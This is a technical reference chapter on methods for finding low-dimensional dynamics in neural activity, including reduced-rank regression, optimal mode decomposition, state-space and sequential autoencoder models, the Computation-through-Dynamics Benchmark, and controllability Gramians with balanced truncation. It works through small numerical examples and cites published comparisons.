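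The estimated information rose until the encoding had two dimensions and each window had two frames, then levelled off. One frame shows the angle, but measuring velocity takes two. The errors in reading the angle and velocity from the encoding also fell sharply at two dimensions and then stayed level. Without this result, the plateau would be weak evidence, because this type of estimator has a ceiling that depends on how many examples it compares. The same check could help choose d and T for DCA.

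Martini and colleagues trained each version from ten random starts and reported the run with the most information on the test videos, so their figures show what the method can achieve rather than its typical performance. They chose the pendulum because its true state is known, and they list strong noise and chaotic dynamics among the conditions still to be tested.

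## Fitting a linear subspace and its dynamics together

Dynamical components analysis chooses a subspace, but the researcher must then fit a model of the dynamics inside it. Joint methods fit the subspace and the model together, so the choice of directions depends on how well the model works in them. Linear joint methods use little more than regression and PCA.

### Reduced-rank regression

Reduced-rank regression finds the k combinations of present activity that best predict the whole next activation vector. It minimises

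⟨‖x(t+1) − Bx(t)‖²⟩ subject to rank(B) ≤ k.

The limit on the rank means that the forecast can use only k numbers computed from x(t). The solution takes three steps:

1. Fit the ordinary regression A = C₁C₀⁻¹ and compute the predictions Ax(t).
2. Run PCA on the predictions, whose covariance is C₁C₀⁻¹C₁ᵀ, and make the first k components the columns of P.
3. Set B = PPᵀA.

The method therefore applies PCA to the predictable part of the activity instead of to the activity itself. In the two-mode example with variances of 1 and 4, it keeps the slow mode, which has more predictable variance.

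*Learning Dynamical Systems via Koopman Operator Regression in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Kostic, Maurer and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to nonlinear features of the state. Reduced-rank regression has the lowest one-step error of any model of its rank, while regression on principal components generally does not. *Sharp Spectral Rates for Koopman Operator Learning* (2023) adds that regression on principal components can also need far more data when the discarded components still have a lot of variance but little of the remaining activity is predictable.

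A good forecast does not guarantee accurate decay times. Kostic and colleagues prove that a small one-step error keeps the estimated eigenvalues close to the true ones if the dynamics are normal, but warn that the estimates can be far off otherwise.

B takes its input from one set of directions and makes its forecast along another. In the previous section's example, where x₂ copies the white noise x₁ one step later, reduced-rank regression with k = 1 uses x₁ to predict x₂ and captures all the predictable variance, 0.90. Fluid dynamicists call the same problem low-rank DMD. Héas and Herzet (2016) showed in *Low-Rank Dynamic Mode Decomposition* that the problem has an exact solution, although the algorithms then in use were all suboptimal.

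### Optimal mode decomposition

Optimal mode decomposition uses a single subspace for reading and writing, so the result is a model of a trajectory within that subspace. Goulart, Wynn and Pearson (2012) introduced the optimisation method in *Optimal mode decomposition for high dimensional systems*, and Wynn, Pearson and colleagues (2013) developed it further in *Optimal mode decomposition for unsteady flows*. It minimises

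⟨‖x(t+1) − VMVᵀx(t)‖²⟩ subject to VᵀV = I

over both the directions V and the transition matrix M. DMD minimises the same error, but only over M, with V fixed to the principal components.

Kwasniok (2022), in *Linear Inverse Modeling of Large-Scale Atmospheric Flow Using Optimal Mode Decomposition*, splits the error into two parts:

⟨‖z(t+1) − Mz(t)‖²⟩ + ⟨‖x(t+1) − Vz(t+1)‖²⟩.

The left part is the forecast error inside the subspace, and the right part is the variance outside it. DMD minimises the right part first and then the left, while optimal mode decomposition minimises the sum. In the two-mode example, keeping the slow mode gives 0.10 + 4 = 4.10, while keeping the fast mode gives 3.84 + 1 = 4.84.

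For any given V, the best M is VᵀC₁V(VᵀC₀V)⁻¹, so the algorithm only has to search over subspaces. It usually starts from the principal components and rotates V until the error stops falling. The search can stop at a local optimum, although Kwasniok found this to be rare and recommends one or two extra random starts for noisy data. It is also slower than DMD, taking Wynn and colleagues 157 seconds instead of 6 on a desktop computer for 1,000 snapshots of 15,600 values and 100 directions. The solutions are not nested, so the best five-dimensional subspace need not contain the best four-dimensional one.

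*Principal dynamical components* uses the same objective but a different search, repeatedly rotating one kept direction towards one discarded direction. Its published cost function includes both the forecast error inside the subspace and the variance outside it, although Kwasniok describes the method as minimising only the former. *Optimal mode decomposition for control* (Mieg and Mönnigmann, 2025) extends optimal mode decomposition to systems with known inputs.

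On the data used for fitting, reduced-rank regression always has the lowest error for a given k, followed by optimal mode decomposition and then DMD, because each method searches a smaller set of models than the one before it. In the copying example, the best single direction for optimal mode decomposition lies halfway between x₁ and x₂ and predicts 0.23 of the variance, compared with 0.90 for reduced-rank regression. With two directions, both methods predict 0.90.

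### Joint fits compared with projection first

Wynn and colleagues simulated two independent variables for 1,000 steps. One had an eigenvalue of 0.5 and noise of variance 1, while the other had no memory and noise of variance 10. When both methods were limited to a single direction, DMD found the direction of the variable without memory and estimated an eigenvalue of 0.028. Optimal mode decomposition found the direction of the other variable and estimated 0.509. But its squared forecast error was only 3% lower than DMD's, because most of the activity was unpredictable noise.

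Kwasniok simulated a system of three variables in which the second strongly drives the first and the third evolves independently. Their variances are about 135, 2.5 and 3, respectively. With two directions, PCA discards the second variable because it has the lowest variance, even though it drives the first. Optimal mode decomposition keeps the first and second variables.

| | Full system | PCA first | Joint fit |
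|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the state kept | 100% | 99.1% | 97.9% |
| Variance of the next state predicted | 97.9% | 86.5% | 96.4% |
| Longest decay time (steps) | 5.0 | 15.4 | 4.1 |
| Largest growth in one step | 3.58 | 0.95 | 3.58 |

The joint fit keeps slightly less variance than PCA but leaves 3.6% of the next state unpredicted, compared with 13.5% when PCA chooses the subspace before the dynamics are fitted. The PCA model has a decay time three times as long as any in the real system and shows none of the temporary growth.

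Kwasniok then compared PCA with the joint fit on 25,000 simulated days from a 231-variable model of the atmosphere. With five directions and a lag of four days, the share of variance predicted within the subspace was 20.4% for PCA and 38.1% for the joint fit. These percentages refer to different subspaces, so part of the gain comes from choosing a subspace that is easier to predict. Forecasting only the highest-variance direction in each subspace is a fairer test, because that direction was nearly the same for both methods. In this test, on the held-out half of the data, joint fits with 10 or 15 directions still beat every PCA model at all forecast horizons, though the gap narrowed somewhat as the PCA models gained directions.

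The evidence from real flow measurements is weaker. Wynn and colleagues used 100 directions to model air flowing over a step, and optimal mode decomposition predicted the coordinates in its subspace with less than a quarter of DMD's error. But they fitted and evaluated both models on the same 200 snapshots, and each model predicted coordinates in its own subspace. A flexible search over subspaces would reduce this error even if it did not improve forecasts of new data.

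### Linear state-space models

The methods so far compute the state directly from one activation vector, so any measurement noise enters the state too. A linear state-space model instead treats the state as hidden:

z(t+1) = Mz(t) + w(t)

x(t) = Lz(t) + v(t).

The latent state is z(t), L maps it to the activations, w(t) is noise that affects later states, and v(t) is observation noise that affects only the current measurement. Artificial networks have no measurement error, so there v(t) stands for activity that the latent state does not explain.

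Suppose a latent variable has variance 1 and keeps 90% of its value at each step, but we observe it with noise of variance 1. The observed activity then has an autocorrelation of 0.45 at a lag of one step and 0.405 at two. Direct regression gives M = 0.45, a decay time of 1.3 steps instead of the true 9.5. A state-space model can recover the true decay time because observation noise reduces both correlations by the same factor, so their ratio is still 0.9.

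At each step, the Kalman filter estimates the latent state by forecasting it with M, then correcting the forecast by a fraction of its difference from the new observation. The fraction is larger when the forecast is uncertain and smaller when observations are noisy. In this example, the filter predicts 56% of the latent variable's variance one step ahead, compared with 41% for the best forecast from a single observation.

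The filter requires the model's parameters, which researchers usually estimate by expectation-maximisation. Starting from a guess at the parameters, the algorithm runs the Kalman filter forwards and a smoother backwards to infer the latent states from the whole recording. It then updates M, L and the noise covariances by regression and repeats both steps. No round lowers the likelihood of the data, but the algorithm can end at a local optimum.

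Fitting the subspace and dynamics together does not guarantee that the dynamics will determine the subspace. Suppose the two modes are spread evenly over 100 units, and each unit has measurement noise of variance 0.5. If the model has one latent dimension and assumes equal, independent noise in every unit, the likelihood favours the fast mode by about 2 nats per time step. This is because the model has to explain all the activity, and its noise term cannot easily absorb a high-variance pattern shared by many units. If the noise covariance is unrestricted, it can absorb either mode, and the likelihood favours the slow mode because its dynamics improve the likelihood by 0.35 nats, compared with 0.02 for the fast mode. But an unrestricted covariance for 100 units has 5,050 parameters.

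### Subspace identification

Subspace identification estimates the same kind of model without iterating. It works because the past of a linear system affects its future only through the latent state. With k latent dimensions, the covariance between past and future windows therefore has rank at most k, however long the windows are. Observation noise that is independent across steps does not contribute to this covariance.

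A typical procedure regresses future windows on past windows, decomposes the predicted futures and keeps the k strongest components as the latent state. Regressing each latent state on the one before gives M, and regressing the activations on the latent states gives L. This amounts to reduced-rank regression on windows. Hines, Spillard and Martin (2025) point out in *TimeCluster with PCA is Equivalent to Subspace Identification of Linear Dynamical Systems* that the procedure has no local optima because every step is linear algebra. They also note that some versions, such as N4SID, first remove the effect of known inputs.

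### PCA on windows of past states

PCA on single states ignores their order, but PCA on windows of T consecutive states takes order into account, because the covariance matrix of the windows includes the lagged covariances C₁ to C_(T−1) as well as C₀.

In the earlier example of a flattened circle, PCA kept x₁ = 10 cos(θt) and lost the direction of motion. A window of two consecutive values of x₁ recovers the direction, but in PCA on these windows the second component has only 2.4% of the variance, so a 90% threshold would still discard it. If each window covers ten steps, which is half a rotation, the two components have equal variance.

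Windows also favour slow activity, because its values within a window are similar and add up along one component. In the two-mode example with windows of ten steps, the slow mode's leading component has a variance of about 8.5, while no component of the fast mode exceeds 6, so PCA now ranks the slow mode first. But if the fast mode had more than 26 times the slow mode's variance, it would rank first even with long windows.

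Hines and colleagues show that PCA on windows performs the same decomposition as a simple form of subspace identification. Stacking the windows as columns gives a block-Hankel matrix, in which each row of blocks repeats the previous one shifted by a step. For a linear system without noise, each column is

[Lz(t); LMz(t); …; LM^(T−1)z(t)],

so the matrix has only as many independent directions as the latent state has dimensions. The principal components recover the latent state, up to an invertible change of coordinates, under these conditions:

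- The windows advance by one step at a time.
- The system receives no input.
- Its dynamics are linear and do not change over time.
- The latent state has no more dimensions than the window has steps, and all of them affect the measurements.
- There is no noise. With noise, the number of components is no longer exact and the researcher has to choose a cut-off.

Hines and colleagues confirmed that the two procedures gave matching coordinates for a simulated series and seasonal carbon dioxide measurements. Both procedures decompose the same matrix, so the match does not show that either found the true state. This form of subspace identification does not separate past from future, so noise can still determine its leading components. In their example with a changing input, N4SID gave a much cleaner trajectory than PCA on windows.

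Neural networks often break these conditions, for example by receiving new input at every token or applying a different rule at each layer. PCA on windows can still be a useful way to include the past, but its components may then not be latent states.

### Collapse and its safeguards

If a joint method scores a subspace only by how well activity in it predicts later activity in it, the method may choose a subspace with almost no activity, which makes the prediction trivial. Requiring orthonormal directions rules out an all-zero projection, but not a direction with hardly any activity.

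To see how the objective affects this, we add two weak directions, each with a variance of 0.01, to the two-mode example. One is white noise, and the other is a slow drift with a correlation of 0.999 between consecutive steps.

| Direction | Error in predicting itself | Error divided by variance | Next-state variance predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow mode, variance 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Fast mode, variance 4 | 3.84 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
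| Weak noise, variance 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Weak drift, variance 0.01 | 0.00002 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

Minimising the raw error selects the drift first and the weak noise second, even though the noise is completely unpredictable. A unit-variance constraint, which is equivalent to dividing the error by the variance, puts the noise last but still selects the drift. It therefore prevents a constant solution but not a trivially slow one. *Dynamical Component Analysis (DyCA)* (Seifert, Korn and colleagues, 2018) uses a related safeguard for nearly deterministic signals, dividing the error in predicting a projection's rate of change by the size of that rate.

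Predicting the full next state selects the slow mode, because a weak direction can explain very little of the total variance. But a fast mode with enough variance would be selected instead. Kwasniok expects this objective to be easier to optimise than the forecast error inside the subspace alone, because the penalty on variance outside the subspace acts as a regulariser.

Another option is to minimize the error in reconstructing the present state plus a weighted error in predicting the next position within the subspace from the current one. In this example, a prediction weight below 0.8 selects the fast mode, as PCA would, a weight between 0.8 and about 10 selects the slow mode, and a higher weight selects the drift. A weight of one is equivalent to predicting the full next state, apart from the ends of the runs.

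Collapse is a greater danger when a neural network computes the latent state, because the network can give every input the same output. *Latent representation prediction networks* (Hlynsson, Schüler and colleagues, 2020) points out that such an output has no prediction error if the predictor returns its input. To prevent this, the paper considers whitening the output, reconstructing the observation, and a contrastive loss, which pushes apart the representations of states that are not one step apart. Asking for simple dynamics makes the problem worse because, as *SJEPA* (2026) notes, a constant representation allows the simplest possible transition rule as well as perfect prediction.

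Many networks penalise low variance instead of fixing it at one. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) proves that this is a weaker safeguard against collapse. For example, if the penalty for complete collapse is 1, collapse can still be the best solution unless some varied representation has a total loss below 1.

The training procedure can also prevent collapse without a constraint or penalty. *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) analyses training in which the linear predictor is optimal at every step and each update to the representation treats its target as fixed. In the idealised case of infinitely small updates, the representation's covariance matrix never changes, so the representation cannot collapse. In experiments, removing either condition made the representation start to collapse.

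## Neural-network models that learn latent dynamics

The joint methods in the previous section assume linear dynamics, and a linear system cannot store a memory as one of several separate stable states, because if it has two fixed points, every point on the line through them is also a fixed point. Neural-network models remove this limit by learning a nonlinear update rule together with the latent state and a readout that maps that state to the activity. They usually reconstruct neural activity better than linear models do, but tests on networks with known dynamics show that a model can reconstruct activity well and still have the wrong dynamics.

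### How a sequential autoencoder works

An autoencoder compresses its input into a code and reconstructs the input from that code. In a sequential autoencoder, the input is a whole run of activity and a dynamical system does the reconstructing. The best-known example is LFADS (latent factor analysis via dynamical systems), which Sussillo, Abbott and colleagues introduced in *LFADS* (2016) for recordings of spikes, the brief electrical pulses of neurons. It processes each run in four steps:

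1. An encoder network reads the run forwards and backwards and outputs a Gaussian distribution, from which the model samples a starting state g(0).
2. At each time step, a controller network combines the encoded run with the model's latest latent factors (defined in step 4). It outputs a distribution for an inferred input u(t), which stands for signals from unrecorded neurons.
3. A recurrent network, the generator, computes the next state, g(t) = F(g(t−1), u(t)).
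4. The readout computes a few latent factors, f(t) = W_f g(t), and from them every neuron's firing rate, r(t) = exp(W_r f(t)), leaving out constant terms.

The logarithms of the firing rates therefore always lie in the subspace spanned by the columns of W_r, apart from a constant shift. Training chooses this subspace along with the dynamics, by minimising a single loss:

−⟨log p(x | r)⟩ + KL[g(0)] + Σ KL[u(t)].

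The left term is small when the observed spike counts x are likely given the rates r. Each KL term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far an inferred distribution is from a fixed prior. These terms limit how much information about the run can reach the generator through its starting state and inputs. Without them, the controller could pass the activity to the generator step by step, and the generator would not need dynamics of its own.

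The factors f can leave out part of the model's state, because the generator can have many more units than there are factors. The next value of f depends on the generator state g, not just on f, so a plot of the factors can omit part of what determines the motion, as a truncated PCA projection can. The encoder also reads the entire run, including later steps, so the model can reconstruct a run accurately without forecasting it.

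Sussillo and colleagues simulated 30 neurons whose firing rates depended on a Lorenz system. LFADS recovered the system's three variables with R² values of 0.83, 0.90 and 0.82. The best of three other methods combined linear dynamics with a neural-network readout and reached 0.78, 0.73 and 0.37. To apply LFADS to activations from an artificial network, a researcher can replace its spike-count distribution with a Gaussian one.

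### Variants of the dynamics

Switching latent models replace the generator with switching linear rules like those described earlier, but they fit the readout and the rules together instead of first fixing the subspace with PCA. In some versions the latent state influences which rule comes next, so each rule can apply in its own region of the latent space. Each rule is easy to analyse through its eigenvalues. But a linear rule has at most one isolated fixed point, so a memory with eight separate stable states needs at least eight rules.

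Neural ordinary differential equations (neural ODEs) keep a single nonlinear rule but compute the change in the state instead of the next state:

z(t+1) = z(t) + α·h(z(t)),

where h is a feedforward network and α a small step size. The network h can be as large as the researcher likes even if z has only three dimensions. In an ordinary recurrent network, by contrast, more capacity means more units and therefore more dimensions.

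Versteeg, Sedler and Pandarinath (2022), in *Expressive architectures enhance interpretability of dynamics-based neural population models*, compared recurrent generators with neural ODEs on spikes simulated from a three-dimensional chaotic system. A recurrent generator needed ten dimensions to reconstruct the firing rates as well as a three-dimensional neural ODE did. They also introduced a score, State R², which measures the share of variance in a model's latent activity that a linear function of the true latent state can explain. The three-dimensional neural ODE scored 0.94, while no recurrent generator scored above 0.69.

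Low-rank recurrent networks restrict the connections instead. Suppose N units follow

τ dr/dt = −r + Jφ(r),

where φ is a nonlinear function applied to each unit. A network of rank k has J = PSᵀ, where P and S have k columns each. The recurrent input is then always a combination of the columns of P, and activity in any other direction decays with time constant τ. Once it has decayed, r = Pκ, and the k numbers in κ follow their own equation:

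τ dκ/dt = −κ + Sᵀφ(Pκ).

The connections thus determine both the subspace, spanned by P, and the dynamics inside it. As in reduced-rank regression, the directions the network reads from (S) can differ from those it writes to (P). For 200 units and rank 5, the model has 2,000 connection parameters instead of 40,000.

### Putting behaviour first

A model trained to reconstruct neural activity is optimised to explain all of it, including activity unrelated to the task. Preferential subspace identification (PSID) modifies subspace identification to extract the latent dimensions that predict behaviour first. It regresses future behaviour on past neural activity and keeps the strongest components of the predictions. It then uses any remaining dimensions to predict the neural activity that the behavioural ones leave unexplained.

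In the earlier two-mode example, suppose an animal's movements depend only on the slow mode. A one-dimensional PSID model would keep the slow mode no matter how much variance the fast mode had. DPAD (dissociative prioritized analysis of dynamics) also learns the behaviourally relevant dynamics first, but it uses recurrent networks, which allow nonlinear dynamics and readouts. Both methods need recorded behaviour, and the leading dimensions depend on which behaviour the researcher measures.

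### Readouts that hide latent activity

A readout is injective if different latent states always produce different activity. Many common readouts are not injective. For example, a linear readout can give zero weight to a latent dimension that still affects how the others change. The model can then improve its reconstruction by using latent activity that has no counterpart in the data.

In *Expressive dynamics models with nonlinear injective readouts enable reliable recovery*, Versteeg, Sedler and colleagues (2023) fit neural ODEs with linear readouts to 12 simulated neurons whose activity was a linear function of three latent variables. The models reconstructed the activity best with more than three latent dimensions, but in ten-dimensional models about six dimensions had no effect on the reconstructed rates.

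Their alternative, ODIN, pads the latent state with zeros until it has one entry per neuron, then applies 20 small nonlinear updates. If each update is small enough, running them all backwards recovers the latent state. On neurons that responded nonlinearly to a three-dimensional system, three-dimensional ODIN models had a mean State R² of 0.93. An ordinary neural-network readout scored 0.89 and a linear one 0.70. As dimensions were added beyond three, the ordinary network's score fell rapidly while ODIN's stayed high. The linear model found the system's three fixed points but missed the rotation around the central one.

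In recordings from a monkey's motor cortex, ODIN with ten dimensions predicted the activity of withheld neurons with a score of 0.333 bits per spike, compared with 0.287 for a linear readout with 25 dimensions and 0.237 for a ten-dimensional LFADS model. A 100-dimensional LFADS model scored higher than all three. The true dynamics are unknown here, so the scores don't establish which model is closest to them.

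Requiring an injective readout also assumes that the recorded activity determines the latent state. If a researcher records only x₁ from the earlier flattened circle, the dynamics still depend on x₂, which cannot be determined from the current value of x₁. The correct latent state then has two dimensions, but no continuous readout from two dimensions to one recorded value can be injective. ODIN also treats the recorded population as autonomous, so it cannot represent input from elsewhere.

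### The Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark

Benchmarks based on real recordings can score reconstruction but not the dynamics. One of them is the Neural Latents Benchmark, which, according to *Machine Learning Methods for Studying Latent Neural Activity Dynamics* (2026), replaced researchers' own test splits with standard ones. Versteeg, McCart and colleagues (2025) therefore built the *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* from artificial networks whose dynamics they could inspect. They make the data in four steps:

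1. Train a recurrent network on a task.
2. Run it on many trials and record its activity.
3. Select some of its units, rescale their activity into firing rates and draw random spike counts from them.
4. Give a latent model the spikes of some simulated neurons and train it to reconstruct the activity of all of them.

The benchmark began with three tasks: remembering three bits, performing 15 cognitive tasks and controlling a simulated arm. The journal version, *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit* (Versteeg, McCart and colleagues, 2026), added a memory task based on oscillations and a near-chaotic matching task. The main scores assess reconstruction, spurious latent activity and inferred inputs.

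| Score | What it measures | Needs the true network |
|---|---|---|
| Rate R² | Match between reconstructed and true firing rates | Yes |
| Co-smoothing | Prediction of spikes from withheld neurons | No |
| State R² | Share of latent activity explained by the true state | Yes |
| Cycle consistency | Share of latent activity recoverable from the reconstructed rates | No |
| Input R² | Match between inferred and true inputs | Yes |

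A network that remembers three bits typically has eight stable fixed points, arranged like the corners of a cube. Versteeg and colleagues fitted 35 neural ODEs to data from such a network, with between 2 and 64 latent dimensions, and supplied the true inputs. The two-dimensional models reconstructed the activity poorly. Larger models reconstructed it well, but State R² and cycle consistency fell as the number of dimensions increased. Models with 8 to 16 dimensions came closest to the true network in how fast nearby trajectories diverge or converge. Reconstruction had stopped improving in this range, and latent activity absent from the true network was just beginning to appear.

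In the oscillation task, a model that reconstructs activity better can also be more misleading. The true network stores which of two stimuli it received by shifting the phase of an internal oscillation. As LFADS models of this network grew, Rate R² rose from 0.68 to 0.77 while State R² fell from 0.97 to 0.92. In the models' latent activity, the two stimuli appeared to be stored as different average levels of activity, although the reconstructed rates did not separate them this way. A researcher who chose the model with the best reconstruction would probably have drawn the wrong conclusion about how the memory works. Because State R² was still high at 0.92, this also shows that a small amount of invented activity can be enough to mislead.

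The thesis *A Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark extended to Neural ODE Models of Perceptual Decision-Making* (2025) found the same problem on a decision task. Models could fit the data without preserving the characteristic timescales of the network that generated the data.

### When inferred inputs replace the dynamics

Models that infer their own inputs can fail in another way, by recovering the correct latent state with the wrong dynamics. Suppose a network holds a value in memory, so that z(t+1) = z(t). A model with no memory can produce the same trajectory from z(t+1) = u(t) if its controller supplies the held value as input at every step.

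Versteeg and colleagues saw this with LFADS on the three-bit task when they varied the penalty on inferred inputs. With a weak penalty, some models reproduced the latent activity almost exactly, but their inferred inputs resembled the network's memory state instead of the brief pulses it had received. These models had none of the expected fixed points, which did appear in models with accurate inputs. Too strong a penalty made the reconstruction worse.

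Co-smoothing and cycle consistency did not identify the faulty models, and Input R² can be computed only when the true inputs are known. Versteeg and colleagues warn that the penalty that worked here is unlikely to suit data with different properties, and they expect that experiments will have to perturb the network or record several areas at once. Sussillo and colleagues had already called separating inputs from dynamics an ill-posed problem. When they tested LFADS on two versions of a chaotic network, it usually detected when a brief input pulse occurred, but in the more chaotic version it also inferred inputs when there were none.

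The input problem is milder in artificial networks, because researchers can usually record the inputs and give them to the model. But known inputs can make a poor model look good. On the arm-control task, even a linear model seemed to capture the latent activity, probably because the supplied inputs already contained much of that activity's structure.

### JEDI and the MemoryPro task

*JEDI* (Jamkhandi, Korojy and colleagues, 2026) fits low-rank recurrent networks to many conditions at once. Each run has its own context vector, which a second network, the hypernetwork, converts into the matrices P and S. Training adjusts the hypernetwork and all the context vectors together to minimise the squared reconstruction error.

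In the MemoryPro task, a network receives a direction, holds it in memory and then responds in that direction. Earlier work had shown that trained networks store the direction as a position on a ring of stable fixed points, which rotates into the output dimensions when the network responds. Jamkhandi and colleagues trained such a network with the benchmark's protocol and fitted JEDI to 2,880 runs, covering 36 directions, 20 variations of each and four periods of the task. They could model each period as an autonomous system because inputs stay constant within it.

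JEDI reconstructed the activity with an R² of 0.94. Jamkhandi and colleagues then searched the fitted networks for states that barely change from one step to the next. They found a central fixed point and an approximate ring of direction-specific fixed points, much like those in the original network.

This is encouraging, but the comparison was visual, with no score for how well the fixed points matched. JEDI also had an easier task than the benchmark's models, since it received the network's activations instead of random spikes. And because every run has its own weights, each fitted network could have just one fixed point, where that run's activity settles, and the points pooled over runs would still form a ring. Showing that one set of weights has the whole ring would be stronger evidence.

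Another of their experiments is less convincing as a test of recovery. They drove a chaotic network with sine waves of 1 to 10 Hz and found that the eigenvalues of JEDI's weights indicated faster rotation at higher frequencies. But only the original network's input changed with frequency, not its connections. JEDI has no input, so its recurrent weights must produce the oscillation. The eigenvalues therefore describe the frequency of the activity correctly but not the mechanism that produced it.

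A version of JEDI with unrestricted weights also reconstructed the simulated activity accurately, though less consistently. Its eigenvalues were scattered with no relation to frequency, and it generalised much worse between tasks. The interpretable weights seem to have come from the low-rank constraint rather than the quality of the fit.

### Many latent models fit the same data

Even a perfect fit does not determine a unique latent model. If h is an invertible change of coordinates, we can replace the state z with h(z), the update rule F with h∘F∘h⁻¹ and the readout G with G∘h⁻¹. The new model produces exactly the same activity.

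This ambiguity is partly harmless, because a smooth change of coordinates moves the fixed points without adding or removing any. It also preserves the eigenvalues of the Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives of the update rule) at each fixed point. But it changes distances, variances and angles in the latent space, so a researcher can conclude little from them.

But a flexible readout can also hide almost all the dynamics. Suppose the latent state counts steps, z(t+1) = z(t) + 1. A readout that assigns the right activation vector to each count reproduces a run perfectly, although the latent dynamics are trivial. The readout can even be injective, provided that the trajectory never visits the same point twice. For several runs, a second latent coordinate that stays constant within each run could identify the run. A counter has no fixed points, which is partly why fixed points are informative.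 Data with many runs that settle near fixed points therefore constrain the model more than data that pass through a region only once.

One response is to choose the model with the fewest latent dimensions that still fits the data. This works only if reconstruction stops improving once the model has the correct number of dimensions. In their 2022 comparison, Versteeg and colleagues found that this happened for two chaotic systems, but that for a third, the Lorenz system, five or ten dimensions fitted clearly better than the correct three. They suggest that the extra dimensions help correct small errors in the starting state, which grow quickly in a chaotic system.

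Surplus dimensions also added false features around the fixed points. Large recurrent generators developed many attracting directions that the real system lacked, and large neural ODEs tended to develop extra decaying oscillations. ODIN discourages these features by forcing latent activity to affect the reconstruction. Cycle consistency can detect them after training, but a model can still pass this test if its spurious activity barely changes the firing rates.

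Another approach is to train several models and trust only the features they share. This filters out features that arise by chance in one training run, but not errors caused by an assumption all the models share, such as a linear readout.

### The cost of tuning

*BrainWideBench* (2026) tunes six settings of LFADS separately for each recording session and task, including the weights of the KL terms. AutoLFADS automates such tuning by training many models in parallel and periodically replacing the worst with slightly altered copies of the best, as *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics* explains. This saves the researcher's time but not computation. AutoLFADS ranks models by their performance on held-out activity, which does not reliably indicate whether their dynamics are right.

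Training times range from minutes to days. In the 2022 comparison, a recurrent model took about 15 minutes to train and a neural ODE about an hour, although fixed time steps can close this gap. JEDI took 1.5 to 2 days on the MemoryPro data and six hours on each of its other datasets. A search over settings multiplies these times by the number of models trained.

### Which of these problems PCA avoids

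Each PCA coordinate is a weighted sum of recorded activations, so PCA cannot produce latent activity that is absent from the recordings. It is also perfectly cycle-consistent, because projecting the reconstruction Vz back onto the subspace gives VᵀVz = z. PCA needs little tuning, since its only main setting is the number of components.

Choosing the number of latent dimensions is still difficult with latent models. For their test on a chaotic network of 50 units, Sussillo and colleagues used PCA to choose 20 dimensions, enough to explain over 95% of the variance.

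LFADS and PCA also both favor activity that contributes a lot to reconstruction, so both may omit a weak slow mode that affects nothing else. They differ when a weak direction drives a strong one. In the flattened circle, PCA discards x₂, but a generator needs x₂ or something equivalent to reproduce x₁, because x₁ alone doesn't determine which way the point is moving.

PCA alone does not model dynamics, so the risk of attributing them to the wrong cause arises when a researcher fits a transition matrix to the components. If an unrecorded input rotates the activity, the fitted matrix will contain a rotation, as JEDI's weights did.

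## Directions that inputs reach and directions that drive later activity

In control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering systems, a direction's importance depends on its relation to inputs and outputs. A direction is highly controllable if a small input can push activity a long way along it. It is highly observable if activity along it has a large effect on later outputs. PCA can measure controllability but gives no information about observability.

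### The two Gramians

Take the linear system with inputs from the start of this reference and add outputs:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

y(t) = H x(t).

The outputs y(t) are whatever the researcher wants to explain, such as a network's answer or the activity of another brain area. If the researcher wants to explain the activity of every unit, H is the identity matrix. All eigenvalues of A must have magnitude less than one for the sums below to converge.

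The controllability Gramian adds up the effects of inputs from all earlier steps:

W_c = BBᵀ + A BBᵀ Aᵀ + A² BBᵀ (Aᵀ)² + …

The smallest total squared input that can take the system from rest to a state v is vᵀW_c⁻¹v. If W_c = diag(100, 1), moving one unit from rest along the first direction requires a total squared input of at least 0.01, while moving one unit along the second requires at least 1.

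The observability Gramian adds up the effects of a state on outputs from the present onwards:

W_o = HᵀH + Aᵀ HᵀH A + (Aᵀ)² HᵀH A² + …

If the system starts at v and receives no further input, its total squared output is vᵀW_o v. Kao and Hennequin (2019), in *Neuroscience out of control*, point out that a brief pulse of input along v produces the same total. A direction can have low observability because activity along it dies away quickly, or because the activity never reaches the directions that contribute directly to the output. They suggest that low observability could explain how one brain area can be very active without affecting another.

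PCA comes in through the covariance. The controllability Gramian satisfies

W_c = A W_c Aᵀ + BBᵀ,

which is the equation that the steady-state covariance C₀ satisfies when the noise has covariance BBᵀ. So if every input channel carries independent white noise of variance one, C₀ equals W_c, and the leading principal components are the most controllable directions. Kumar and colleagues put this in terms of volume: for inputs of a fixed size, the principal subspace is the one in which they can reach the largest volume of states.

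The covariance equals the Gramian only for the inputs that drove the recorded activity. A researcher who plans to stimulate the network through other channels needs the Gramian for a different input matrix B. If the inputs are correlated over time, as the words of a text are, the covariance also reflects those correlations and no longer equals the Gramian.

The matrix H does not appear in the covariance, so PCA cannot detect which directions affect the output. This does no harm in the special case where A is symmetric, noise enters all directions equally, and all activity counts as output, because the two Gramians are then identical.

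### Balanced truncation

Balanced truncation ranks directions by combining how strongly inputs reach them with how strongly they drive later activity. Corbin and Kramer (2026), in *Nonlinear balanced truncation model reduction through scalable Taylor series*, trace the method to a 1981 paper by Moore. Earlier theory removed only the parts of a system that had no effect on the relation between inputs and outputs. Moore saw that parts with almost no effect could also be removed.

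The method has four steps:

1. Choose the inputs and outputs, and compute W_c and W_o.
2. Factor them as W_c = XXᵀ and W_o = YYᵀ, and compute the singular value decomposition YᵀX = UΣRᵀ. The diagonal entries of Σ are the balanced values, which engineers call Hankel singular values.
3. Keep the k largest values and the matching columns of U and R, and form Φ = XR_kΣ_k^(−1/2) and Ψ = YU_kΣ_k^(−1/2).
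4. Use z(t) = Ψᵀx(t) as the reduced state. Its transition matrix is ΨᵀAΦ, its input matrix is ΨᵀB and its output matrix is HΦ.

If all the values are kept, this is a change of coordinates that makes both Gramians equal to Σ, which is why it is called "balanced". When both Gramians are already diagonal, the balanced value of each direction is the square root of the product of its controllability and observability. Suppose W_c = diag(100, 1) and W_o = diag(0.0001, 1).

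| | First direction | Second direction |
|---|---|---|
| Controllability | 100 | 1 |
| Observability | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Share of variance under white-noise input | 99% | 1% |
| Balanced value | 0.1 | 1 |
| Share of expected squared output | 1% | 99% |

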